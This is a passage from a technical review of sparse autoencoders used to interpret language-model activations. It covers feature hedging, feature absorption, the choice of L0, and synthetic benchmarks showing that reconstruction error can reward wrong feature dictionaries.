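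O'Neill and colleagues' argument also weakens Song and colleagues' explanation of why TopK SAEs agree so well. Song and colleagues prove that a dictionary satisfies the spark condition if the encoder can exactly recover every $k$-sparse code from the activation it decodes to. An encoder gives only one output per activation, so it could not recover two different codes that decode to the same activation. But when two or more features can be active, a linear encoder with TopK can recover every code exactly only if $C$ is the identity matrix, which is impossible with more latents than dimensions. The uniqueness theorem still holds, since a dictionary can satisfy the spark condition without such an encoder, but it does not show that TopK training leads to a unique solution.

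O'Neill and colleagues measured the amortisation gap on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features. They compared the SAE with three alternatives:

- A multilayer perceptron (MLP) encoder has a hidden layer between the activation and the code.
- SAE with inference-time optimisation (SAE+ITO) keeps the SAE's dictionary but searches for the best code for each input.
- Sparse coding also searches for each code, and learns its own dictionary.

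They tested these methods in three settings, although not every method applies to each:

| Known in advance | Code MCC | Dictionary MCC |
|---|---|---|
| True codes | Widest MLP about 0.1 above SAE | Not applicable |
| True dictionary | MLP nearly 10% above SAE; SAE+ITO highest | Not applicable |
| Neither | Sparse coding over 10% above the others | MLP and sparse coding about 10% above SAE |

The first setting gives the clearest evidence that the encoder is limited, because the SAE and the MLP learned to predict the same known codes. The gap between them was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. In the third setting, SAE+ITO predicted codes about as well as the ordinary SAE, which suggests that a better search helps little when the dictionary is poor.

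Reconstruction error barely reflected these differences. When O'Neill and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, sparse coding had only slightly lower error than the SAE at each L0 but consistently higher code MCC.

Negative strengths may partly explain the search methods' advantage, since O'Neill and colleagues also describe drawing strengths from a normal distribution. A ReLU latent that matched a feature perfectly when its strength was positive, and was zero otherwise, would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with that feature. The MLP also ends in a ReLU, so this does not affect its comparison with the SAE.

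O'Neill and colleagues then trained three methods on layer 9 of the language model GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4o explain 500 latents per method from the inputs that activated them most. A second copy of GPT-4o used each explanation to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The F1 scores below compare those predictions with the latent's real activations, not with a true feature.

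| | SAE | MLP | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised mean squared error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| L0 | 35.7 | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| Median interpretability F1 | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

The MLP was best on both measures. The SAE had a lower error than sparse coding but was no more interpretable. The drop in error from the SAE to the MLP was smaller, but it came with a large gain in F1. This is weak evidence about reconstruction as a metric because sparse coding used only about half as many latents per input as the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues also say that they had not optimised sparse coding for an experiment of this size.

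### Too few latents

Reconstruction can be misleading when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that such an SAE can lower its reconstruction error by mixing correlated features into one latent, which they call feature hedging.

Consider an SAE with one latent and no biases. A parent feature and a child feature have perpendicular directions of length 1 and always occur at strength 1. The input is the parent alone with probability 0.20, the parent plus the child with probability 0.05, and zero otherwise. Suppose the latent's direction is tilted from the parent towards the child by an angle $\theta$, and the encoder and decoder use the same direction. The mean squared error is:

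$$0.20 \sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

With no tilt, the SAE reconstructs the parent perfectly and misses the child completely, giving an error of 0.050. The error reaches its minimum of 0.038 when $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, a tilt of about 13 degrees. The latent then has a cosine of 0.973 with the parent.

| | True parent direction | Tilted direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.050 | 0.038 |
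| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| L0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Dictionary MCC | 1 | 0.973 |
| F1 for the parent | 1 | 1 |

Tilting the latent raises the squared error on the parent alone from 0 to 0.05, but lowers it on the pair from 1 to 0.55. For small angles, the increase is proportional to $\theta^2$ and the reduction to $\theta$. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the total error even if the child is very rare.

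In this example, the wrong direction would score better on reconstruction at matched L0. PW-MCC would not reveal the problem either, because every successful training run would find the same tilted direction and the score would be 1. How much the error matters depends on how the latent is used. The tilted latent still detects the parent perfectly, but someone who added its direction to an activation to strengthen the parent would also add some of the child.

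Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs, with biases, on data with the same probabilities. The latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of that with the parent, close to the calculated ratio of 0.24. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the child never occurs without the parent and the mixed latent fires no more often than the correct one.

They also tested features that were correlated but could each occur alone. A strong enough L1 penalty could prevent the mixing when the correlation was positive. When it was negative, the latent contained a negative amount of the other feature regardless of the penalty's strength. Giving the SAE a second latent solved both problems, but for a parent and child feature, a second latent leads to feature absorption instead.

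Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing training, alongside copies without the new latents. If an old latent contains part of a feature that had no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the old one. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions.

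In Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, this measure was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, but it stayed above zero even at 65,536 latents. In one case, the new latent responded to CSS scripts in web pages, and the old latent that lost most of the new direction responded to the HTML attribute that links to them. The drop in wider SAEs is better evidence of hedging than the fact that the measure stays above zero, because random directions may be too lenient a baseline. Ordinary training noise and new latents probably both tend to lie along directions in which the activations vary.

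### Too few active latents

An SAE can have enough latents overall but too few active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 5 perpendicular features, with 2 active on average. One feature was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the correlated feature, with the same sign as the correlation.

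A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned the true directions. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, whereas at an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true dictionary and the same L0 had an error of 4.88.

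They found the same reversal across L0 values below 11. So when L0 is too low, an SAE can have the true dictionary without having a good curve of reconstruction against L0. If having the true dictionary is what makes an SAE good, this contradicts Karvonen and colleagues' view that a good SAE must have a good curve. The SAE's codes would still be incomplete, since an SAE limited to 5 active latents cannot represent 11 active features.

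Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error in this situation. Suppose latent $i$ fires on some inputs where feature $j$ is present but latent $j$ misses the cut. Let $p$ be the probability of such an input, and tilt latent $i$ slightly, from $d_i$ towards $d_i + \varepsilon d_j$. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the slope of the expected error is:

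$$-2\,p\;\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$$

The average is over those inputs, where both strengths are positive, so the slope is negative and a small tilt lowers the error. In the one-latent example above, the slope is −0.1.

The proof assumes an SAE without biases, which limits what it explains. Under that assumption, any features that occur together produce positive mixing, even if they are independent or negatively correlated. The trained SAEs had biases, and they showed no mixing for uncorrelated features and negative mixing for negatively correlated ones. A decoder bias probably accounts for the difference, because it can supply the average amount of a missing feature. Chanin and colleagues saw this in a one-latent SAE. When a second, independent feature was present 20% of the time, the decoder bias contained its direction at a strength of 0.2, and the latent contained none of it.

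Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. Mixing the same feature into many latents makes their directions more alike, which raises this average. On the synthetic data, the average was lowest at the true L0.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, a small open model from Meta. The average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best on a set of more than 100 sparse-probing tasks at about that L0. Most public SAEs in their survey had an L0 below 100, and the range of 20 to 200 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend lies almost entirely below the estimate of about 200.

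The estimate is rough. For one layer of Gemma-2-2b, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the method mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When they trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6 instead of 11.

### Looking beyond reconstruction and sparsity

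*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that L0 and reconstruction error are not enough to judge an SAE. It adds a measure of polysemanticity, the mixing of several features in one latent. Like MCC on synthetic data, this measure depends on a model of how features generate the activations.

Another option is to add information about the features to the training loss. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that process images in small patches. A standard SAE treats each patch separately, although an object usually covers several neighbouring ones. The paper's loss encourages one part of the code to be similar across neighbouring patches and leaves another part free to represent local detail.

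On synthetic data, the new SAE recovered the true concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 settings. The data had the spatial structure that the method assumes, which partly explains this success. But on activations from DINOv2, a vision model, the new SAE's latents also corresponded more closely to visual concepts, even though its reconstruction was worse.

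## Why training for sparsity produces feature absorption

An SAE with a latent for each of two related features can avoid hedging. But if the specific feature never occurs without the general one, training tends to produce feature absorption, in which the latent for the general feature stops firing whenever the specific feature is present.

### A general latent with exceptions

Two features are parent and child if the child never occurs without the parent. The standard example comes from Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, the paper that named the problem. The parent is "starts with S" and the child is the word "short". An SAE with two latents can represent the pair in two ways:

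| Solution | Latent | Fires on | Direction it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | Parent latent | Every word that starts with S | "starts with S" |
| | Child latent | "short" | "short" |
| Absorption | Parent latent | Every word that starts with S, except "short" | "starts with S" |
| | Child latent | "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |

Both solutions reconstruct the word "short" equally well, but the first needs two latents and the second needs one, so training for sparsity favours the second. In that solution, every example on which the parent latent fires starts with S, so a researcher who looked only at those examples would wrongly conclude that it detects the letter reliably.

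Chanin and colleagues describe absorption as a case where the parent latent fails to fire on some inputs and a more specific latent supplies the parent's direction on them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it more broadly, as any failure of the parent latent on part of the child concept, which would also cover an encoder that simply missed weak cases. Chanin and colleagues also separate absorption from harmless feature splitting, in which, for example, a general "starts with L" latent splits into one for capital L and another for lowercase l, neither of which has hidden exceptions.

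*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in another sense: one parent direction represents several active children at once, and the reconstruction loses their individual differences.

### Why the loss favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case. Let $d_1$ be the parent's direction and $d_2$ the child's, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Every active feature has strength 1, and the SAE has no biases. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The encoder rows $e_1, e_2$ and decoder columns $w_1, w_2$ are:

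$$e_1 = d_1 - \delta d_2, \qquad e_2 = d_2$$

$$w_1 = d_1, \qquad w_2 = d_2 + \delta d_1$$

At $\delta = 0$ each latent tracks one feature, and at $\delta = 1$ absorption is complete. Only three kinds of input can occur, because the child never appears alone:

- **Parent alone**, with probability $p_{10}$. The parent latent outputs 1 and the child latent 0, so the reconstruction is $d_1$.
- **Parent and child**, with probability $p_{11}$. The parent latent outputs $1 - \delta$ and the child latent 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)d_1 + d_2 + \delta d_1 = d_1 + d_2$.
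- **Neither.** Both latents output 0, and so does the decoder.

The reconstruction is perfect in all three cases, whatever the value of $\delta$. The sparsity cost, which is the average sum of the latents' strengths, does depend on $\delta$:

$$p_{11}\big[(1-\delta) + 1\big] + p_{10} = p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

The sparsity loss falls by $p_{11}$ as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Since the reconstruction error is zero throughout, even a tiny sparsity penalty favours absorption. The loss starts falling as soon as $\delta$ rises above 0, so the correct solution is not even a local minimum.

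One detail exaggerates the benefit. The column $w_2$ has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of the usual 1. With a column of length 1, the child latent must fire more strongly, and the cost becomes:

$$p_{11}\big(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\big) + p_{10}$$

This still falls all the way to $\delta = 1$, but the total saving is about $0.59\,p_{11}$ instead of $p_{11}$.

More seriously, the proof assumes perpendicular features with fixed strengths, and it compares only the solutions in a family that Chanin and colleagues chose. A solution outside that family could have a lower loss, and training might not reach full absorption.

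Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, removes several of these restrictions by deriving a condition that every local minimum of the L1-penalised loss must meet. If two latents have unit-length directions at an angle $\theta$, then $1 - \cos\theta$ must lie within the range of the second latent's values on inputs where the first is off, after those values are divided by the second latent's overall average.

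If the second latent fires only when the first does, every result is 0, and the condition requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which means the two directions are identical. A pair of latents that faithfully tracks a parent and a child therefore cannot be a local minimum at any other angle. Full absorption meets the condition because the child latent fires exactly when the parent latent does not. If the child is present on 5% of inputs, the results range from 0 to 20, and the required value is only 0.29.

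Dorrell's result doesn't assume perpendicular features or fixed strengths, but it doesn't account for the limits of a one-pass encoder. It also isn't specific to absorption, since splitting the parent into several mutually exclusive latents would also satisfy it. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of this splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others".

Dorrell also tested an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found no violations in 14 million ordered pairs of latents. This is weak evidence, because a pair can pass on the strength of a single token where the child latent fires without the parent. Pairs can still fail the test, as 146 did when the same SAE was applied to layer 4.

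Another explanation is that training gets stuck at a partial minimum, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) shows that hierarchies make certain firing patterns possible, such as one latent firing for border collies and another for all other dogs, and connects these patterns to partial minima. On this account better optimisation might avoid absorption, whereas in the proof above absorption has a lower loss than the correct solution.

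The proof seems to explain the "short" example better than Tang and colleagues' analysis does. They approximate the loss by considering each feature on its own, which leaves out the inputs where parent and child occur together. Their partial minima also have a positive reconstruction error, while absorption in the simplest toy model occurs with almost perfect reconstruction.

### Absorption in toy models

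Chanin and colleagues tested the prediction on four perpendicular features, each with strength 1, in a 50-dimensional space. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They trained an L1-penalised SAE with four latents on 100 million activations.

When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then allowed the second feature to occur only with the first, keeping its overall frequency at 5%. The latents for the two unrelated features stayed correct, but the parent and child showed full absorption. A companion post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, lists sample outputs:

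| Input | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 0.99 | 0 |
| Parent and child | 0 | 1.42 |

The value 1.42 is close to $\sqrt{2}$, the strength needed to reconstruct both features from a unit-length direction halfway between them. The parent latent's decoder direction was still correct, but its encoder had gained a negative component along the child feature's direction.

Absorption can also occur when feature directions are not perpendicular. The post reports it with 10 features in 9 dimensions, where the cosine between each pair of features had a magnitude of about 0.1.

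Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ, so the post also tested an SAE whose encoder and decoder were forced to share weights. The SAE then recovered the true features in both toy settings, although with 10 features it no longer reconstructed the activations perfectly. This result supports the proposed mechanism, but sharing weights has not been a reliable fix. A follow-up post, *Broken Latents*, found that it failed in toy models with fewer latents than features. SAEs trained with shared weights on Gemma-2-2b still appeared to have absorption or something similar.

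Absorption also occurs without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on 12 features, allowing an average of 2 active latents per input. The parent feature appeared in 40% of inputs, the child appeared in 60% of those, and each of the other ten features appeared in 15% of inputs. The SAE again absorbed the parent into the child latent.

An average input contains 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 features, which exceeds the budget, so an SAE with one latent per feature would have to leave something out. Absorption saves one latent on the 24% of inputs that contain the child, which lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90. Absorption therefore improves reconstruction at this fixed L0. With a budget above 2.14, both solutions could reconstruct these noiseless data perfectly, and the loss would be the same for both.

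### Partial absorption

Full absorption works only if the parent and child always have the same relative strength, because a single latent adds its direction in fixed proportions. Chanin and colleagues therefore let the parent's strength vary around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 according to the companion post. The parent latent now fired weakly alongside the child latent:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
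|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child latent contributes about 0.78 of the parent feature's direction, and the parent latent adds the rest. If the parent feature's strength drops below 0.78, there is nothing left to add, so the parent latent does not activate. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

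Recall is a poor measure of partial absorption because it counts any non-zero value as firing. If the strengths are normally distributed, the parent latent misses only about 1.4% of child cases, and its overall recall is 99.7%. Yet when both features have strength 1, the latent's value is less than a quarter of the parent's true strength. The correlation between the latent and the parent is about 0.92, so code MCC reflects the fault better than recall does.

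Partial absorption does not require a strict hierarchy. In another test, 5% of the child feature's occurrences came without the parent, and the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. In a similar experiment, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* quadrupled the L1 penalty, and the parent latent stopped firing when both were present.

With the stronger penalty, absorption did damage the reconstruction. When the child occurred alone, its latent fired at 0.70, which adds about half of the child's direction and half of the absent parent's. The squared error on such an input is about 0.5. But if the child is present on 5% of inputs, the inputs where it occurs alone make up only 0.25% of the data, and their error is about 0.4% of the total variance.

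The effect also occurs outside toy data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found both the familiar hard form of absorption and a continuous, soft form in SAEs trained on visual data.

### Scoring absorption with each metric

The family of solutions in the proof allows an exact comparison of the metrics. Suppose, as in the four-feature toy model, that the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%. The last two rows of the table add 98 other features that the SAE recovers perfectly.

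| | No absorption ($\delta = 0$) | Half ($\delta = 0.5$) | Full ($\delta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explained variance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparsity cost | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| L0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Parent latent's recall | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Parent latent's recall on child cases | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Parent latent's F1 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Code MCC, two features | 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
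| Dictionary MCC, two features | 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Code MCC, 100 features | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.9987 |
| Dictionary MCC, 100 features | 1 | 0.9989 | 0.9971 |

Under full absorption, the parent latent fires on 20% of inputs and the parent is present on 25%, so recall is 0.20/0.25 = 80%. Precision is still perfect. The correlation between the two is:

$$\frac{0.20 - 0.25 \times 0.20}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times 0.20 \times 0.80}} \approx 0.87$$

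The child latent fires exactly when the child feature is present, so its correlation is 1. The parent latent's correlation is 0.87, so code MCC is (0.87 + 1)/2 = 0.93. The parent latent's direction matches the parent feature exactly, so its cosine is 1. The child latent's direction is halfway between the two features, so its cosine with the child feature is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. Dictionary MCC is therefore (1 + 0.71)/2 = 0.85.

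The three solutions have the same reconstruction error, and the worst one, full absorption, has the lowest sparsity penalty. A researcher who compared SAEs by reconstruction and L0 would therefore choose full absorption.

Both versions of MCC detect absorption in the pair, but averaged over 100 features they fall by less than 0.003, which is easy to mistake for variation between training runs. Mean F1 also barely changes, to 0.999. If absorption affected all the features in this way, the averages would fall to the values for the pair, so a high MCC rules out widespread full absorption of this kind.

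Scores that match each latent to its nearest feature are also unstable here. The child latent's direction is equally close to the parent and the child, so a tiny change can decide the match. The latent's F1 is 1 if it is matched to the child, but only 0.33 if it is matched to the parent, because its recall is then 20%. Matching it to the parent also lowers uniqueness for the pair from 1 to 0.5, because both latents then count as copies of the parent.

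Even the parent latent's own scores can look good if the child is rare. If the child occurs in only 1% of the inputs that contain the parent, then under full absorption the parent latent has a recall of 99% and a correlation of 0.99 with the parent, but it misses every input that contains the child. To find that gap, researchers have to measure recall separately on those inputs. They can still recover the parent's presence from the code, because the parent is present whenever either latent fires, but they have to know which child latents to include.

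## Synthetic experiments that compare reconstruction with code recovery

Most of the toy models described so far have no more than a few dozen features. Three studies from 2026 trained SAEs on synthetic data with between 3,000 and 17,000 features. In each study, at least one SAE design reconstructed the activations fairly well but recovered the true features badly.

### High explained variance with the wrong directions

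Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions. The features switched on independently of each other, with 20 active on average and strengths mostly close to 1. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so it could in principle have matched the true dictionary exactly. The study used 32 times as many features as dimensions because SAEs for language models often have that ratio of latents to dimensions. Earlier synthetic studies had typically used about twice as many.

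The researchers measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and its nearest latent. They ran the test once with equal firing rates and once with long-tailed rates, which ranged from about 0.0003% to 6% of inputs.

| | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, long-tailed rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
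| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal rates, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67% of the variance. With long-tailed rates, all four designs explained about 71%, although TopK recovered around five times as many features as the others.

An SAE can explain 67% of the variance with wrong directions because it has 3,200 latents in a 100-dimensional space. If the latents pointed in random directions, the closest one would have a cosine of about 0.35 with any given activation, so subtracting its contribution would remove about 12% of the activation's squared length. Repeating this 20 times, each time with the latent that best fits the remainder, would remove more than 80%. A one-pass encoder cannot search this way, and trained latents are not random. But the calculation suggests that explaining 67% of the variance is weak evidence that an SAE with so many latents per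 dimension has found any true features.

Crowding also makes the codes hard to compute, even with the right dictionary. If a TopK encoder's rows are the true directions, the latent for an active feature receives about 1 from its own feature, plus interference from the others with a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. A latent for an inactive feature receives only the interference, but there are about 3,180 such latents. By this estimate, around 13 of the 20 largest outputs would belong to inactive features. TopK's 99.9% recovery therefore applies to its dictionary, and its codes may have been mostly wrong.

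Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions than a limit on the average. They also call its advantage an artifact of the simple data, because TopK did not stand out when they compared trained SAEs with partly random ones on language-model activations.

### Why frequent features win

The training loss is an average over inputs, so a latent that tracks a feature lowers the loss only when that feature is present. If the feature fires with probability $p_i$ and strength $c_i$, and its direction has length 1, the most that a dedicated latent can save is roughly:

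$$p_i\,\mathbb{E}[c_i^2]$$

In the long-tailed data, all features have the same distribution of strengths, so the saving from each feature is proportional to its frequency. The saving is about 20,000 times larger for the most frequent features than for the rarest. Rare features also provide few training examples, since the rarest appear about three times in a million activations.

The distribution of rates shows how little the rare features matter to the loss:

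| Features, from most to least frequent | Share of all firings |
|---|---|
| Top 8% | 55% |
| Top 43% | 98.6% |
| Bottom 50% | 0.7% |

Almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent. The 43% of features that TopK recovered would therefore include nearly every feature present on a typical input, and missing the other 57% would lose only about 1% of the variance. For the other three designs, the recovered features account for 50–59% of the firings. The rest of their 71% explained variance presumably came from latents that matched no single feature.

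Matryoshka SAEs recovered slightly more features of medium frequency than the others, but they missed some of the most frequent ones.

### A larger benchmark with hierarchy and correlation

Independent features cannot produce absorption, and they give an SAE less reason to mix features than correlated ones do. SynthSAEBench, the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, includes both hierarchy and correlation. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and its generator makes each activation in five steps:

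1. It draws a normally distributed number for every feature. The numbers are weakly correlated because they share 25 random factors.
2. It switches a feature on if the number exceeds a threshold, which depends on how frequent the feature should be. The frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution, with a few common features and many rare ones.
3. It gives each active feature a random strength, with an average between 4 and 5.
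4. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees with four children per parent and three levels below the root. A child can fire only with its parent, and no two children of the same parent can fire together. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
5. It multiplies the strengths by the feature directions, adds up the results and adds a small constant offset.

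On average, 34 features are active on each input. The generator raises the initial probabilities of child features to compensate for the firings that the hierarchy removes.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents on 200 million activations each: L1-penalised ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and matching pursuit. They did not include plain TopK. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and trained five SAEs at each setting. For most designs, the variation between runs was too small to see on their plots. By contrast, they describe the scores in *SAEBench*, which uses real language models, as noisy.

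Matryoshka SAEs had the best dictionary MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but their explained variance was poor. Matching pursuit had the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly on all three measures. Someone who chose a design by its curve of reconstruction against L0 would have picked matching pursuit and rejected Matryoshka.

This pattern largely held when the researchers changed the correlations, firing rates, hierarchy depth and variation in strength. Stronger correlations raised explained variance for every design except Matryoshka, but slightly lowered F1, as feature hedging would predict. The researchers attribute the Matryoshka exception to latents that almost never fired.

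No SAE came close to the performance of a supervised classifier. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent features and obtained a mean F1 of 0.974 (precision 0.980, recall 0.968). The comparison favours the probes, which had labels and a separately tuned cutoff for each feature. An SAE's latents may also track rarer features than those the probes were tested on.

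However, a set of 4,096 linear probes has the same form as a one-pass SAE encoder with 4,096 latents and a threshold for each, so such an encoder could detect the features with an F1 of about 0.97. This suggests that the SAEs fell short mainly because unsupervised training did not find the right weights, not because the encoder was too simple. This argument applies only to detecting which features are active, since computing their exact strengths is harder.

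### Precision, recall and variation in strength

Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, and no setting gave a near-perfect F1. This is probably partly because the SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, too few to have a separate latent for every active feature. If an SAE's L0 equals the true value of 34, some latents must therefore fire for features they do not track. This may be why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 of about 25 suited most designs. In their earlier experiments with 50 features, the best L0 was also below the true value when the SAE had too few latents.

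When the researchers increased the standard deviation of firing strengths from 0.5 to 10, dictionary MCC rose and F1 fell for every design. They suggest that very strong firings make a feature's direction easier to learn, while very weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference by other features. A researcher who reported only MCC would conclude that the SAEs had improved, although their latents had become worse at detecting features.

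Part of the fall in F1 may come from how the test counts firings. The generator sets negative strengths to zero, so with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of firings would have zero strength. These still count as firings under the paper's definitions, but no SAE could detect them, so recall could not exceed about 67%.

L1-penalised SAEs had the highest MCC of all designs when the strengths varied most, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they do not know why. A ranking from one synthetic setting may therefore not hold in another, even when both come from the same generator.

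### Conflicting results for Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs were among the worst designs in one study and the best in the other. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, which makes the conflict sharper. They measured recovery with MMCS, the average cosine with the nearest latent:

| | MMCS, L0 of 20 | MMCS, L0 of 100 | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 |
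|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

Matryoshka came last on both measures. Its MMCS was nearly the same as BatchTopK's at an L0 of 20 but clearly lower at 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka ahead of BatchTopK on the same benchmark.

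No experiment has isolated the cause, so the following explanations are inferences from how the studies differ.

**Hierarchy.** A Matryoshka SAE's nested prefixes suit data with a small set of frequent, general features. SynthSAEBench has 128 root features, and the first prefix of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs also had 128 latents. The first data set of Korznikov and colleagues had no general features, so the early latents would have had to approximate thousands of unrelated ones. *Beyond SAEs* tested 16 synthetic settings without hierarchy or correlation, and Matryoshka recovered the dictionary less well than TopK in all of them. But hierarchy cannot be the whole explanation, because Matryoshka also came last when Korznikov and colleagues used SynthSAEBench.

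In their own data, Korznikov and colleagues used as many latents as features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a quarter as many latents as features. A narrow SAE can represent only some of the features, and the Matryoshka loss may steer it towards general ones that are easy to match. A wide SAE also needs latents for rare features, where this steering helps less.

**Recovery measure.** A narrow SAE that learned a limited set of features very cleanly would score well on MCC but badly on MMCS, which also includes the features it lacks. TopK's MMCS of 0.825 also suggests that the SAEs in the two studies were not comparable. An SAE with 4,096 perfect latents would average only about 0.36 over all 16,384 features, so Korznikov and colleagues must have either used far more latents or averaged over latents instead of features.

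Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adapted the loss that revives inactive latents to work separately on each Matryoshka prefix. This improved the results, especially at low L0.

Of these, the choice of recovery measure seems to matter most for interpreting published rankings, because it can reverse a ranking without any change to the SAEs. Scoring one set of trained SAEs with MCC, MMCS and F1 would show how much of the disagreement the measure explains.

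### Matching pursuit and the case for stronger encoders

Matching pursuit can avoid the amortisation gap because it searches for each code instead of computing it in one pass. If weak encoders were the main problem, matching pursuit should recover the features better than a standard SAE.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features fixed, which increases the overlap between feature directions. Greater overlap lowered explained variance for the other designs, but for matching pursuit it raised explained variance while lowering MCC and F1. They conclude that matching pursuit overfits because it uses accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction without learning the features.

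The crowding calculation shows how this can happen. With 4,096 random directions in 256 dimensions, 25 greedy steps would remove more than half of the squared length of an arbitrary vector, compared with less than a fifth in 1,536 dimensions. In a more crowded space, a search can reconstruct more of a vector with the wrong latents, so the loss penalizes an incorrect dictionary less.

*Beyond SAEs* found the same problem in different data. With 12,288 equally frequent features in 768 dimensions, matching pursuit explained 57% of the variance, more than any of the five other existing designs tested, but its code MCC was only 0.02. In four easier settings it recovered both the dictionary and the codes well, so it does not always overfit, but its explained variance does not show when it has.

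The result limits the case for stronger encoders but does not refute it. O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders that had to predict known codes, so a stronger encoder could not gain by using wrong latents. In matching pursuit, the search and the dictionary develop together, guided only by reconstruction. A search can improve the codes for a correct dictionary and still make it easier for training to settle on a wrong one.

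*Beyond SAEs* separated these two effects by keeping the dictionaries of trained SAEs fixed and searching for better codes. The result depended on how good the dictionary already was:

| SAE and number of features | Dictionary recovery | Code MCC, original encoder | Code MCC, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-penalised ReLU, 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| TopK, 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
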